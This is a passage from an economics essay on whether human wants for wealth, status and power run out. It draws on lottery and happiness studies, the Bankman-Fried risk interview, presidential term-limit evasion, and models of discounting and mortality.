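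Golosov and colleagues used US tax records to compare 90,731 people who had won at least $30,000 in a lottery with people who won in later years. Winners' yearly wages fell by about 11 per cent. For every $100 won, earnings fell by $2.30 a year, about twice as much as in Sweden. They fell by $1.30 in the poorest quarter of households and $3.10 in the richest. That could mean that richer people are closer to having enough, but high earners also lose more dollars than low earners when they take the same amount of time off.

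Heirs also work less. In *The Carnegie Conjecture*, Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen (1993) tested the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie's claim that large inheritances discourage work. They matched the estate records of people who died in 1982 with their heirs' tax returns for 1982 and 1985, leaving out heirs over 58 so that retirement would not distort the result (Christian Science Monitor, *New Report Says Legacy May Stall Heirs' Motivation*). A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. Among single workers who inherited at least $150,000, 18.2 per cent left the labour force within two to three years (IZA World of Labor, *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply*). More than four in five kept working, although $150,000 in 1982 was worth roughly half a million of today's dollars.

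Evidence from inheritances is weaker than evidence from lotteries, because people do not inherit at random. Heirs of large estates grew up in richer families, and many knew the money was coming and could have planned their careers around it.

All these studies measure how people trade work for free time. They do not show that winners stopped wanting money, and most of the prizes were too small to test that. Half of the American winners gained about $44,000 or less after tax, far less than the sums people in the 33-country study chose for their ideal lives. For the lawyer who could run for parliament, the results suggest that a more comfortable life would make her a little less willing to give up her evenings, but not that it would end her ambition.

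### Whether more money keeps making people happier

If wants run out, the happiness that money brings should level off too. *Income and emotional well-being* (2024) traces the dispute over whether it does among Americans. Kahneman and Deaton's 2010 analysis of more than 450,000 Americans found that day-to-day emotional well-being rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising, while people's evaluation of their lives as a whole kept improving as income rose.

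The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth challenged the plateau in 2021, using an app that asked more than 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments. Their well-being kept rising beyond $75,000, by about the same amount each time income rose by a given percentage. In 2023 he, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers worked through the disagreement together and concluded that well-being levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people, at around $100,000. *Income and emotional well-being* instead places a plateau at around $200,000 for both happy and unhappy people.

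Few people in such samples are very rich, so in 2024 Killingsworth compared these samples with surveys of people worth millions or billions of dollars. The wealthy were substantially happier than people who earned more than $500,000 a year. The happiness gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

This proportional relation is logarithmic, so happiness would keep rising at every income. But the comparison doesn't show that wealth caused the difference, since cheerful people may be better at getting rich. Scores also can't rise forever on a scale with a maximum. Many people in the 33-country study gave an ideal sum far below the fortunes of Killingsworth's wealthy respondents, so people may also stop wanting more while more would still make them happier.

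### Why the rich go on saving

Rich people's behaviour suggests that many of them still want more. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), the economist Christopher Carroll argued that the usual account, that people save to spend later in life, cannot explain how much the richest households save, and neither can a wish to leave money to their children. He proposed that rich people either value wealth for its own sake or get something from holding it, such as power or social status.

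A simplified version of this idea shows how a limited want for comfort can coexist with an unlimited want for wealth. Suppose a person divides her resources between spending, *c*, and wealth that she keeps, *w*, and that her utility is −1/c + ln(w + 100). Only the second term can grow without limit. She starts to keep wealth when another unit of it adds as much utility as another unit of spending, which happens when 1/(w + 100) equals 1/c². With 10 units she spends everything. With 100 she spends about 14 and keeps the rest, and with 10,000 she spends 100 and keeps 9,900. Her resources grow a hundredfold between the last two cases and her spending only about sevenfold, but more wealth always raises her utility.

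Some economists now build models of the whole economy in which people value wealth beyond what it can buy. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019) cites as evidence brain scans in which winning or losing money activates similar reward areas to food and drugs. The scans do not show that the want for wealth is unlimited, since food activates these areas too and hunger is satiable. The paper's model assumes that people enjoy wealth for the status it brings, so what matters is how much they have relative to others. If that is right, a rich person can lose status when others get richer, even without losing any money.

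### Happiness with a ceiling and a moving reference point

Even if happiness has a ceiling, people may never stay near it. The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker developed this argument in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They asked what happiness function would best motivate people to do things that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, given two biological limits: happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and people cannot notice very small differences in it.

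Suppose a hunter brings home 100 units of food on an average day if she tries hard and 95 if she doesn't. Luck varies the catch around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Her happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she can't notice a difference in expected happiness smaller than 0.01. (The figures are invented.)

If her happiness rose evenly from 0 with no food to 1 with 1,000 units, trying hard would raise it by only 0.005 on average. She wouldn't notice, so she would have no reason to make the effort.

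Now suppose her happiness jumps from 0 to 1 when her catch passes 97.5 units. She passes that mark on about 60 per cent of days if she tries hard and 40 per cent if she doesn't. The difference in expected happiness is 0.2, which she will notice. No other function within the same limits gives a larger difference, because this one assigns full happiness to every catch that is more likely when she tries hard and none to the rest. If her catch follows a bell curve, the mark that does this is halfway between her average catch when she tries hard and her average when she doesn't.

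Then she moves to richer hunting grounds, where she averages 200 units if she tries hard and 195 if she doesn't. She would now pass the old mark practically every day without trying, so the mark has to rise to 197.5 to keep motivating her. Once it does, she is happy on 60 per cent of days, exactly as before, although she brings home twice as much food. In Rayo and Becker's model, people therefore have bounded happiness but keep striving, because their reference point rises with their own success and that of the people around them.

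A moving reference point can change how much risk the governor will take. Suppose her utility is 1 if her holdings are above the reference point and 0 if they are below it. While her province is above that point, staying at home already gives her the maximum, so she will march only if she is certain to win. If the reference point then rises above what she has, staying is worth no more to her than failing, and the chance of success she needs before marching drops to zero. A smoother utility function would produce a less extreme change, but she could still be cautious one year and reckless a few years later with the same province.

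### How long satisfaction lasts

Rayo and Becker's model doesn't specify how quickly the reference point moves in real life or whether it catches up completely. *Subjective functions* (2025) lists evidence that people adapt to good fortune, including a 1978 study in which lottery winners were no happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. It also describes a gambling experiment in which people's momentary happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors, the differences between what they got and what they expected. This is close to what the model predicts.

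However, the 1978 study included only 22 winners, and later work contradicts it. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They reported in 2020 that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, with no sign of the effect fading. The effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller.

Country-level evidence also suggests that adaptation is incomplete, at least among the poor. Oparina and her co-authors found that rising incomes increase happiness over time in low-income countries, though their results for middle-income countries were mixed. If reference points always caught up with income, economic growth would not make people happier in the long run, which is roughly what Easterlin claimed. People seem to adapt less to being able to feed their children than they might to owning a better car.

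Wants for comfort therefore run out for most people, and the effect can last. The Swedish winners worked less for at least a decade. But the level at which people have enough depends on what they are used to and what those around them have, so it can rise over a career. A minority want wealth itself. Across the 33 countries, Bain puts the share who chose $100 billion at less than a quarter, and those people valued power more than the rest did. A general account of why people stop when they have enough is least reliable for this minority, who have the most reason to keep going after they are comfortable.

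## Whether wants for status and control run out, and who reaches the top

People want high office for more than the comfort it pays for. They may want respect, or control over their own lives and other people's, which a comfortable person can lack. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, the economist Keynes (1930) distinguished absolute needs from relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They satisfy relative needs only by rising above other people and feeling superior to them. Keynes expected prosperous countries to meet absolute needs within about a century, after which working three hours a day would content most people. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

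Economic growth cannot satisfy a relative need. If every family on a street enlarges its house by the same amount, none gains on its neighbours. Growth may also be slow to satisfy some absolute needs. People value medical treatment whatever their neighbours receive, and they spend more and more on it as they get richer. One person can still satisfy a relative need by ranking above the people she compares herself with, and how hard that is depends on who they are.

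### Respect in small groups

A country of 50 million adults has one head of government. If each adult belonged to one group of 20, such as an office or a choir, the country would have 2.5 million people who came first in something. Someone who belonged to five such groups, and was ranked at random in each, would have a 23 per cent chance of coming first in at least one and a 56 per cent chance of coming in the top three in at least one.

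In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), the economist Robert Frank argues that people accept lower wages for this kind of rank. The best salesman in an ordinary firm accepts less than he could earn at a firm with better salesmen, because he enjoys being the best. The weakest salesman in the firm earns more than his sales justify, because he would not put up with being last for less.

On Frank's argument, able people have a reason to decline promotion even if they never tire of admiration. A lawyer whose whole town respects her would enter parliament as one of several hundred members, many of them better known than she is. She would gain the power to help make laws, but for some years she would no longer be looked up to every day. If she stays in her town, she will seem to an outsider to have had enough status, but she may only be protecting what she has.

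There is good evidence that people want status for its own sake. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, and distinguish it from power and wealth. Their review concludes that the desire for status is fundamental, because people's well-being, self-esteem and health seem to depend on their status. People also make an effort to gain it, for example by choosing roles and groups in which they will rank higher.

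The respect that matters most for happiness may come from people's face-to-face groups. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) compared this respect with income and education in four small studies. In one, 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities, rated how much they admired one another. The researchers measured respect by combining these ratings with the students' ratings of themselves and the number of leadership posts they had held. Students with more respect were happier, while their family's income made no difference. In an online survey of 315 Americans, respect in people's three most important groups predicted happiness better than income and education did, even after allowing for how outgoing people were. Respected people seemed to be happier because they felt more powerful and more accepted in those groups.

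Another 228 people looked at a picture of a ladder and compared themselves with those on either the top or the bottom rung. When the ladder ranked people by respect, those who compared themselves with the bottom felt happier than those who compared themselves with the top. When it ranked them by wealth, education and jobs, it made no difference which rung they compared themselves with. Finally, 116 business students answered questions a month before they graduated and again nine months later. Those who felt more respected in their new workplaces than they had among their classmates became happier, and those who felt less respected became less happy. Household income rose sharply on average over the same period but did not predict happiness.

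Anderson and colleagues suggest that people may get used to a higher income but not to the respect of people they know. If so, a moving reference point would matter less for local respect than for money, and a person who had that respect could stay satisfied. But nine months is a short time to judge this, and the graduates rated their own standing, so they may have felt more respected because they were happier. The four studies show that a small group can supply something people want, but none checked whether extra respect stops adding to happiness at some level.

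Keynes suspected that wants for status may not run out, and an experiment in *Striving for superiority* supports him. The 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. The want for respect is therefore partly relative, and only a few members of any group can satisfy it fully.

Those few can still be content if they go on comparing themselves with the same group. In two studies in *Subjective Social Status and Well-Being* (2015), people's judgements of their standing among those near them were distinct from their judgements of their standing in wider society, so a person can feel high in one and low in the other. Success makes wider society harder to ignore, because it brings people into contact with others who have done better. Plutarch reports that Julius Caesar, who later became first in Rome, said while passing through a poor Alpine village that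 he would rather be first there than second in Rome.

### Freedom from other people's control

A powerful position gives a person influence over others and autonomy, which means freedom from others' influence. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) reports nine studies in Europe, the United States and India that tested which of these makes people want power. Some studies measured how people experienced their positions and how much power they wanted, and others changed these experiences experimentally. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, but experiencing it as influence did not predict wanting it. Gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

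The desire for autonomy can be satisfied because autonomy has a natural limit. Once nobody can tell a surgeon when to work or which patients to see, a hundred more employees will not make her freer, and may make her less free because she has to manage them. Influence, however, can keep growing until a person controls everyone.

People can also get autonomy without power. M. Ena Inesi of London Business School and her co-authors argue in *Power and Choice* that power over others and choice in one's own life both satisfy a need for personal control, so one can substitute for the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, people who lack power want more choice, and people with plenty of choice strive less for power. A lawyer with savings and her pick of clients may have as much control over her own life as a government minister, and so little reason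 to envy the minister.

But how much power a person needs to be autonomous depends on what she is trying to do. The surgeon is autonomous once nobody interferes with her clinic. A president who wants to remake her country will experience judges, newspapers and opposition parties as interference, and she can be free of them only by controlling them. The desire for autonomy, which most people can satisfy with something like a private practice, leads her to seek almost unlimited power.

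Having power may also make people want other things more. Guinote's review of psychological research describes how power makes people pursue whatever they consider important with more drive. If that is a building project or a cure for a disease, this is compatible with the result that autonomy reduces the desire for power. For many politicians, though, it includes staying in office.

The nine studies also report averages across participants. Most people in them may have cared little about influence, which would explain why gaining it didn't reduce their desire for power. The averages could still include a few people who want influence over others and cannot get enough of it.

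### Why a small minority can fill the top posts

Suppose that one adult in 10,000 has an open-ended goal that power would help them pursue. A country of 50 million adults would then have 5,000 such people, far more than it has ministries, army commands or large banks. They could fill every top post even if everyone else were content.

A rough model, with invented figures, shows how much the contentment of the majority helps this minority. Suppose all 5,000 of the minority start a political career, and so does one in 10,000 of everyone else, which adds another 5,000. Reaching the top takes five promotions, and both groups are equally good at winning them. Before each promotion, half of the remaining ordinary candidates decide that they have gone far enough, while the minority always continue. By the fifth promotion, only 156 ordinary candidates are left for every 5,000 from the minority. People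 with open-ended goals began as half of the candidates and end up with about 97 per cent of the top posts. If only one in ten ordinary candidates dropped out each time, the minority would still hold 63 per cent.

Satiation explains why most people stop seeking more status and control, but it also leaves the top posts to those who don't stop. So the behaviour of typical people is a poor guide to how rulers behave.

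The model leaves out reasons why the minority might do worse. Voters and party colleagues may distrust obvious ambition, and people who are never satisfied may be hard to work with. The figure of one in 10,000 is also a guess. A far larger share of people chose $100 billion in the 33-country study, but they gave up nothing to do so.

Differences in willingness to gamble have a similar effect. Suppose 5,000 people stake everything they own on ten coin tosses in a row, doubling their money with each win. About five of them will win all ten and end up with 1,024 times what they started with. Nobody who played safe will be nearly as rich. Anyone who studied only the richest people would find these gamblers and miss the others, who lost everything.

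### Causes without a stopping point

Keynes expected some people to go on chasing wealth after everyone had enough. He called them "purposive", meaning that they cared more about the remote results of their actions than about the actions themselves. Such a man, Keynes wrote, "does not love his cat, but his cat’s kittens", and does not really love the kittens either, only the kittens' kittens. But Keynes thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for other people after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself.

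The exception matters because many people's satiable wants can add up to a want that hardly diminishes. A donor might want to help a billion people, each of whom lives on $1,000 a year and has logarithmic utility. Her first billion dollars gives each of them one dollar. Her second gives each another dollar, worth only 0.1 per cent less to them. Even her hundredth billion does about 91 per cent as much good as her first. If she spent the money on herself, she would run out of things she wanted long before she had spent that much. At this scale her utility from money is almost linear, although each person she helps has sharply diminishing returns.

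Some causes have an end, as the campaign against smallpox did once the disease was gone. Someone who wants to relieve suffering in general, or to make a nation great, will never reach such a point. Giving up a cause may also feel worse than giving up a luxury. Doing without a second yacht harms nobody, but a donor who believes that each extra donation saves a life cannot stop without accepting that someone will die.

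Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, applied this reasoning to his own career. He was a leading supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and set out to make a fortune and give most of it away. In Patel's interview *Sam Bankman-Fried*, he said that extra money loses its value much faster for a person than for the world, so someone thinking only of herself should choose a safe career, while an altruist should accept more risk. Patel asked whether, in the long run, the richest people would all be philanthropists of this kind. Bankman-Fried thought the idea had some merit. He expected people who want to help the world to be over-represented among the most successful and perhaps also among the least successful, as the coin-tossing example would predict.

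### Staking the world repeatedly

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen tested how much risk Bankman-Fried would accept, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Cowen asked whether a utilitarian like Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the total happiness they produce, should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

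Bankman-Fried accepted on the condition that the second Earth was in a separate universe, since otherwise people might have settled it anyway. He also wondered how anyone could be sure of the odds. Cowen objected that if Bankman-Fried kept playing, nothing would be left. He replied that the game might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

One round produces 1.02 Earths on average (0.51 × 2), which is slightly better than keeping the one that exists. After *n* rounds, the average is 1.02^n and the chance that anything is left is 0.51^n:

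| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if something is left | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | About 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | About 1 in 700,000 | About 1 million | 1.49 |
| 100 | About 6 in 10^30 | About 10^30 | 7.2 |

The expected number of Earths rises with each round because the prize grows slightly faster than the odds of winning it shrink. After every win, a player with linear utility therefore prefers another round to stopping, and so is certain to lose everything eventually.

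An open-ended goal does not have to lead to ruin. A player with logarithmic utility would also always want more Earths, but she would refuse any gamble that risked her only one. If she could stake a fraction of what she had at the same odds, she would stake 2 per cent each time, and after 10,000 rounds she would typically have about seven times what she started with. Ruin is nearly certain for Bankman-Fried's player because he has linear utility and must stake everything each time.

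In his interview with Patel, Bankman-Fried defended his neutrality about risk by imagining two drugs, one with an even chance of saving a person in Bangladesh and the other with an even chance of saving a person in Mexico. Each person wants to live whether or not the other does, so it does not matter whether the drugs tend to succeed together or separately. That is a good argument about the drugs, but it does not justify Cowen's game, in which everyone alive on the first Earth has a 49 per cent chance of dying in the first round and the reward is that other people will exist somewhere else. Most people on the first Earth would surely refuse. The game appeals only to someone who thinks that creating new people makes up for the deaths of those already alive.

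FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the staff of Bankman-Fried's grant-making Future Fund resigned, according to 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022). 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had presented him as a positive example, withdrew its endorsement. The collapse does not prove that he ran his company according to his answers to Cowen, and people often accept things in thought experiments that they would refuse in life. But he had already made billions of dollars when he spoke to Cowen, and he was explaining in public why no amount would be enough.

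### Presidents at the end of their terms

Presidents who reach a term limit have already held the highest office for years, so if power satisfied people, they should be among the most satisfied. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 cases in 106 countries, between 2000 and 2018, in which a president's final permitted term was due to end. At least a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay in office, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. About two thirds of the attempts succeeded.

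The study counts 60 attempts, which is 26 per cent of 234, so the figure of a third presumably leaves out presidents who lost office before their limit arrived. Six of the 60 were meant to benefit a past or future president instead of the one in office. Forty relied on amending the constitution. Other presidents adopted a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked judges to reinterpret the limit, postponed elections, or chose a successor they could control, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev. None simply ignored the constitution. Freedom House (2026) reports that in 2025 presidents in Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau cleared the way to extend their time in office.

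We would expect this if politics selects people whose wants do not run out. But some of these presidents may have had all the power they wanted and stayed because, like the ruler who expects her successor to imprison her, they were afraid to leave. Fruhstorfer points out in *Costs and Benefits of Accepting Presidential Term Limits* that a president who leaves loses power, opportunities for personal enrichment and protection from prosecution. Baturo (2010) argues in *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* that what presidents stand to lose helps to explain why some scrap their limits while others step down. He considers office especially valuable where the public sector is large and corruption is common.

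The threshold formula shows how fear can look like unlimited ambition. Take a president with u(x) = −1/x who has 1 unit of resources in office. She would keep it if she overstayed successfully and have 0.1 left if she tried and failed. If she could retire safely with 0.9, she would need a 99 per cent chance of success before trying to stay. If she expected prosecution to leave her with 0.12, a 19 per cent chance would be enough. Her wants are equally limited in both cases, but at the two-in-three success rate that Versteeg and colleagues found, she would try to stay only in the second. (The figures are invented, and a failed attempt usually costs a president reputation and political support, not nine tenths of everything she has.)

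Whether presidents try to stay past the end of their terms also depends on whether they expect to succeed. In the 21st century, only one court, in Colombia, has stopped such an attempt, and courts have more often helped the president. Most failed attempts met widespread popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned down the parliament building. Presidents in countries with strong democratic institutions may leave on time because they want no more power, or because they know they could not get away with staying.

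### Leaders who left

George Washington declined to seek a third term in 1796, when no law prevented one. Nelson Mandela left office in 1999 after one term, although South Africa's constitution allowed two. Brazil's president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva dismissed his supporters' proposal for an amendment that would let him seek a third consecutive term. President Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania said he was not afraid to change the constitution for his "personal interest", but he stepped aside while members of his party were petitioning to remove the presidential term limit.

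A leader who leaves office on time has not necessarily had enough power. Mandela was 80 when he left, so age may have been a reason. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he wanted to stay but never tried because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues do not count this as an attempt, so their figures understate how many presidents wanted more time. Brazil allows former presidents to return after a gap, and Lula won the presidency again in 2022. The legal scholars Dixon and Landau argue that presidents are more likely to obey a limit that lets them come back later than one that bans them for good.

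These cases show that some people give up great power without a fight, and Bankman-Fried's case shows that some people have goals that no amount would satisfy. The cases don't show how common either kind of person is. Historians write about the general who seizes the capital and the one who famously goes home to his farm, but rarely about the colonel who never considered a coup. Measuring how common each kind is would require listing everyone who had a realistic chance of gaining more power, then counting how many took it. Versteeg and colleagues come close for presidents, because they can list everyone who faced a term limit, whether or not they tried to stay. Generals, party leaders and company founders have no legal date by which they must choose, so even making the list would be hard.

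## How death and impatience shrink distant payoffs

The governor's march on the capital takes a few weeks, but reaching high office usually takes decades. People serve in remote postings or work for little pay on other people's campaigns, and some die before they get there. Even those who expect to live that long may care less about a reward thirty years away than about the same reward next year. Economists can describe both the risk of death and this impatience with the same formula.

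### Death as a form of discounting

Suppose a clerk will receive a title in thirty years if she is still alive, and the title is worth nothing to her if she is dead. Her *mortality hazard*, *m*, is the chance that she will die within the next year, given that she is alive now. If *m* is 1 per cent every year, her chance of living to receive the title is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. If she maximises expected utility, she would therefore give the title about 74 per cent of the weight of one she could have today, even if she were perfectly patient.

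If she is also impatient, the weight falls further. Let *d* be the yearly rate at which impatience alone reduces it. After *t* years impatience leaves a weight of about e^(−dt), and the risk of death leaves about e^(−mt). Multiplying the two gives

weight on a payoff *t* years away = e^(−(d + m)t)

so her discount rate is simply *d* + *m*. With 3 per cent for impatience and 1 per cent for death, the title counts for 30 per cent of its immediate value.

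The idea goes back to Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), which *A life cycle overlapping generations model* credits as the first study of how an uncertain lifespan affects spending. In 1985 the economist Olivier Blanchard simplified it by assuming that the hazard of death is the same at every age, so a 900-year-old is as likely to survive the next year as a nine-year-old. This makes the mathematics easy, but it matters a good deal for the governor, as shown below.

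The formula applies only to payoffs that end when the person dies. If the clerk wants her daughter to be safe, her own death does not make that safety less valuable.

### The risk of dying at different ages

The actual risk of death rises steeply with age. The figures below are for Americans and come from *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), with the ten-year chances calculated from its counts of survivors.

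| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of living ten more years | Average years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.22% | 97% | 41.0 |
| 50 | 0.39% | 94% | 32.0 |
| 60 | 0.88% | 88% | 23.6 |
| 70 | 1.8% | 76% | 16.0 |
| 80 | 4.6% | 44% | 9.4 |
| 90 | 13.8% | 8% | 4.6 |

After 40, the yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight or nine years. The table applies 2024 death rates to all future years and averages the healthy with the sick, so a fit 60-year-old politician probably has better odds of survival than it shows.

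In midlife, even mild impatience reduces the value of distant rewards much more than the risk of death does. An impatient person who discounts at 3 per cent a year gives a reward ten years away 74 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. At 40, the risk of dying first reduces that weight by less than a further 3 per cent. The two effects are about equal for a 70-year-old, and the yearly risk of death passes 3 per cent at 76. A 40-year-old who turns down a post because its rewards are ten years off is therefore more likely to be impatient than worried about dying.

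### A bid for power that takes thirty years

Suppose the governor cannot take the capital by force but could try to win it slowly. She would have to give up her province and live for *T* years on 0.1 units, the same as if she had failed, while she built a party. Then, with probability *p*, she would win the 1,000,000 units and keep them for life. Otherwise she would stay at 0.1.

Compare each choice with a life spent entirely at the losing level. Staying at home is better than that by u(c) − u(L) in every year from now on. The slow bid is better by p × (u(W) − u(L)) on average, but only in the years after *T*. If the hazard is constant, a stream of benefits that starts in *T* years is worth e^(−(d + m)T) times as much as the same stream starting today. The bid is worthwhile only if

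p > p* × e^((d + m)T)

where p* is her threshold for a bid without delay. At 4 per cent a year, a wait of thirty years multiplies the threshold by e^1.2, or about 3.3. The table gives the results for the utility functions used earlier, including one with an elasticity of 1.61, the average estimate for the United States and the United Kingdom. "Never" means that she would refuse even if she were certain to win.

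| Governor's utility | No delay | 5 years | 30 years | Longest wait she would accept for a certain win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | About 1 in a million | About 1 in a million | About 3 in a million | 348 years |
| Logarithmic | 14% | 17% | 47% | 49 years |
| Elasticity 1.61 | 75% | 92% | Never | 7 years |
| −1/x | 90% | Never | Never | 2.6 years |

The effects of satiation and discounting multiply. The governor with u(x) = −1/x already needs a 90 per cent chance, so anything that raises her threshold by more than a ninth rules out the bid. She isn't especially impatient, and would wait two years for a certain victory, but she has nearly enough already, so a little discounting stops her. The logarithmic governor would take a quick gamble on a one in seven chance, but needs close to even odds when the prize is thirty years away.

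Discounting alone barely restrains the linear governor. Her threshold triples to three in a million, but almost any politician has at least that chance. Discounting matters more when the prize is smaller. With a thirty-year wait, her threshold would rise from 9 per cent to 30 per cent if the capital offered only ten times what she has, and she would never make the bid if it offered only twice as much. Most careers offer prizes closer to these than to a million-fold gain. Discounting may therefore explain why people decline slow, ordinary promotions, but not why anyone declines a real chance of ruling a country.

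Delay raises the governor's threshold only if she also has to make sacrifices while she waits. If she could build her party in secret while keeping her province, waiting would not change her threshold, because her life until the day of the bid would be the same whether or not she made it. Bostrom makes this point when he says that discounting reduces the present value of the losses from a later expansion as well as the gains. The logarithmic governor's threshold would be 14 per cent if she sacrificed nothing while waiting, 24 per cent if she had to live on half her present resources, and 47 per cent if she had to live in near-total poverty. So discounting limits an exile who has to give up everything first more than a minister who can plot while in office.

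### Growing old while waiting

The constant hazard leaves out the most important thing about a human lifespan, which is that people have fewer years left as they age. With a hazard of 1 per cent a year at every age, the governor would have a hundred years left on average when she started her bid at 40, and still a hundred if she won at 70, whereas a real person of 70 has about 16.

The life table allows a more realistic calculation. An American of 40 has 41 years left on average, of which about 13 fall after her 70th birthday, counting people who die before 70 as having none. By spending thirty years in poverty, she gives up 41 years in her province for a chance at 13 years in the capital. Even if she is perfectly patient, her threshold rises by a factor of 41/13, or about 3.2. Impatience of 3 per cent would raise it by a factor of 2.5 if she never aged. Mortality and impatience together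 raise it by a factor of 5.7, compared with 3.3 in the simple model, so the logarithmic governor now needs an 82 per cent chance of winning.

Death therefore reduces the value of a distant payoff in two ways. A person may die before it arrives, and if she survives, she has less time left to enjoy it. The yearly risk of death captures only the first effect. A 40-year-old has an 81 per cent chance of reaching 70, so she will probably live to collect her prize, but she will not have it for long. For a single payoff in thirty years, such as a medal, impatience matters more than the risk of dying. For a position she wants to hold, the shortness of her remaining life matters at least as much as impatience.

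Neither matters much to the linear governor, whose threshold rises to about five in a million.

### What experiments find

The calculations so far have used an invented 3 per cent for impatience. Economists measure the real figure by asking people to choose between money now and a larger sum later, and changing the larger sum until they switch. Someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $133 in a year has a discount rate of 33 per cent.

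Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 927 such estimates from 56 studies. The average was 80 per cent a year and the median 37 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers tend to drop estimates that make no sense, such as a negative rate, but keep implausibly large ones. When Matousek and colleagues corrected for this, several methods gave averages between 15 and 33 per cent, and they prefer 33 per cent because it is the most cautious correction. They admit the correction could be too strong. Experimenters may design their questions to measure low rates more precisely, which would produce the same pattern, and some experiments offer only larger later sums, so they cannot record a negative rate.

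At a discount rate of 33 per cent a year, a reward next year counts for 75 per cent as much as the same reward today. A perfectly patient person would need to be about 96 for the risk of death alone to justify discounting this steeply. A reward thirty years away counts for about 1/5,200 as much as the same reward today. At this rate, the logarithmic governor would refuse any bid that took longer than seven years, even if she were certain to win. But the linear governor would still accept thirty years of exile for about a 0.5 per cent chance of victory.

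Rates like these can't describe how people plan their lives. Someone who really gave next year's money three quarters of the weight of today's would never save for retirement at ordinary interest rates. Satiation may be part of the explanation. Most experimenters assume that utility from money is linear, so they treat a person who refuses an extra $33 next year as impatient, when the extra $33 may just be worth little to her. A shortage of cash may also contribute, since a person who needs to pay the rent will take $100 today however patient she is. Matousek and colleagues consider this likely, because people are less patient about health, which they cannot borrow or save, than about money.

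Measured discount rates are also higher in laboratory experiments than in field experiments, and students seem less patient than mixed groups of adults. The rates do not differ systematically between real and hypothetical money.

### Discounting that slows down over time

The formula e^(−(d + m)t) assumes that weight falls at the same rate every year. People's choices often fit a *hyperbolic* curve better, on which the rate is high for short delays and lower for long ones:

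V = A / (1 + kD)

Here *A* is the amount of the reward, *D* is the delay, *V* is what the delayed reward is worth now and *k* measures how steeply the person discounts. The reward loses half its value when *kD* equals 1, which takes 77 days if *k* is 0.013 a day.

On this curve, a reward one year away is worth 17 per cent of its immediate value, as if the person discounted at 475 per cent a year. A reward thirty years away is worth 0.7 per cent, which is equivalent to an average rate of only 18 per cent a year. At a constant rate with the same 77-day half-life, the reward thirty years away would be worth almost nothing.

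A person who discounts like this changes her mind as time passes. With *k* at 0.013, she would take $100 today over $150 in 60 days, because the later sum is worth only $84 to her now. If the choice were between $100 in 365 days and $150 in 425, she would pick the $150, and then regret it when the year was up. A young officer with such preferences could sincerely plan a long climb to the general staff and still choose the easier posting each time one came up. She would look unambitious to her colleagues, although at any given moment she wanted a high rank in twenty years.

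A questionnaire about sums of money in the coming weeks and months can reveal preferences like these, but not how far ahead a person's ambitions reach. With *k* at 0.013, a prize ten years off keeps 2 per cent of its value and one forty years off keeps half a per cent. Values this low would make medical training, long apprenticeships and most political careers unreasonable for anyone who followed the curve, yet plenty of people undertake them.

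Other researchers describe the same tendency with a constant discount rate plus a single extra penalty on everything that is not immediate. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimate that people multiply later sums of money by about 0.94, a small penalty, and other later rewards by about 0.75. Since the penalty is the same for next year as for the year 2056, it does little to distinguish long plans from medium ones and mainly discourages people from starting. An unpleasant step that the officer must take today weighs about a third more, relative to later non-monetary rewards, than it would if she could put it off until next month.

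### What very long leases suggest

House prices offer evidence about much longer periods. In the United Kingdom and Singapore, a buyer can own a home permanently (a freehold) or for a fixed term of 99 to 999 years (a leasehold). The difference in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical 100-year leasehold is what buyers pay today to have the home after the first 100 years.

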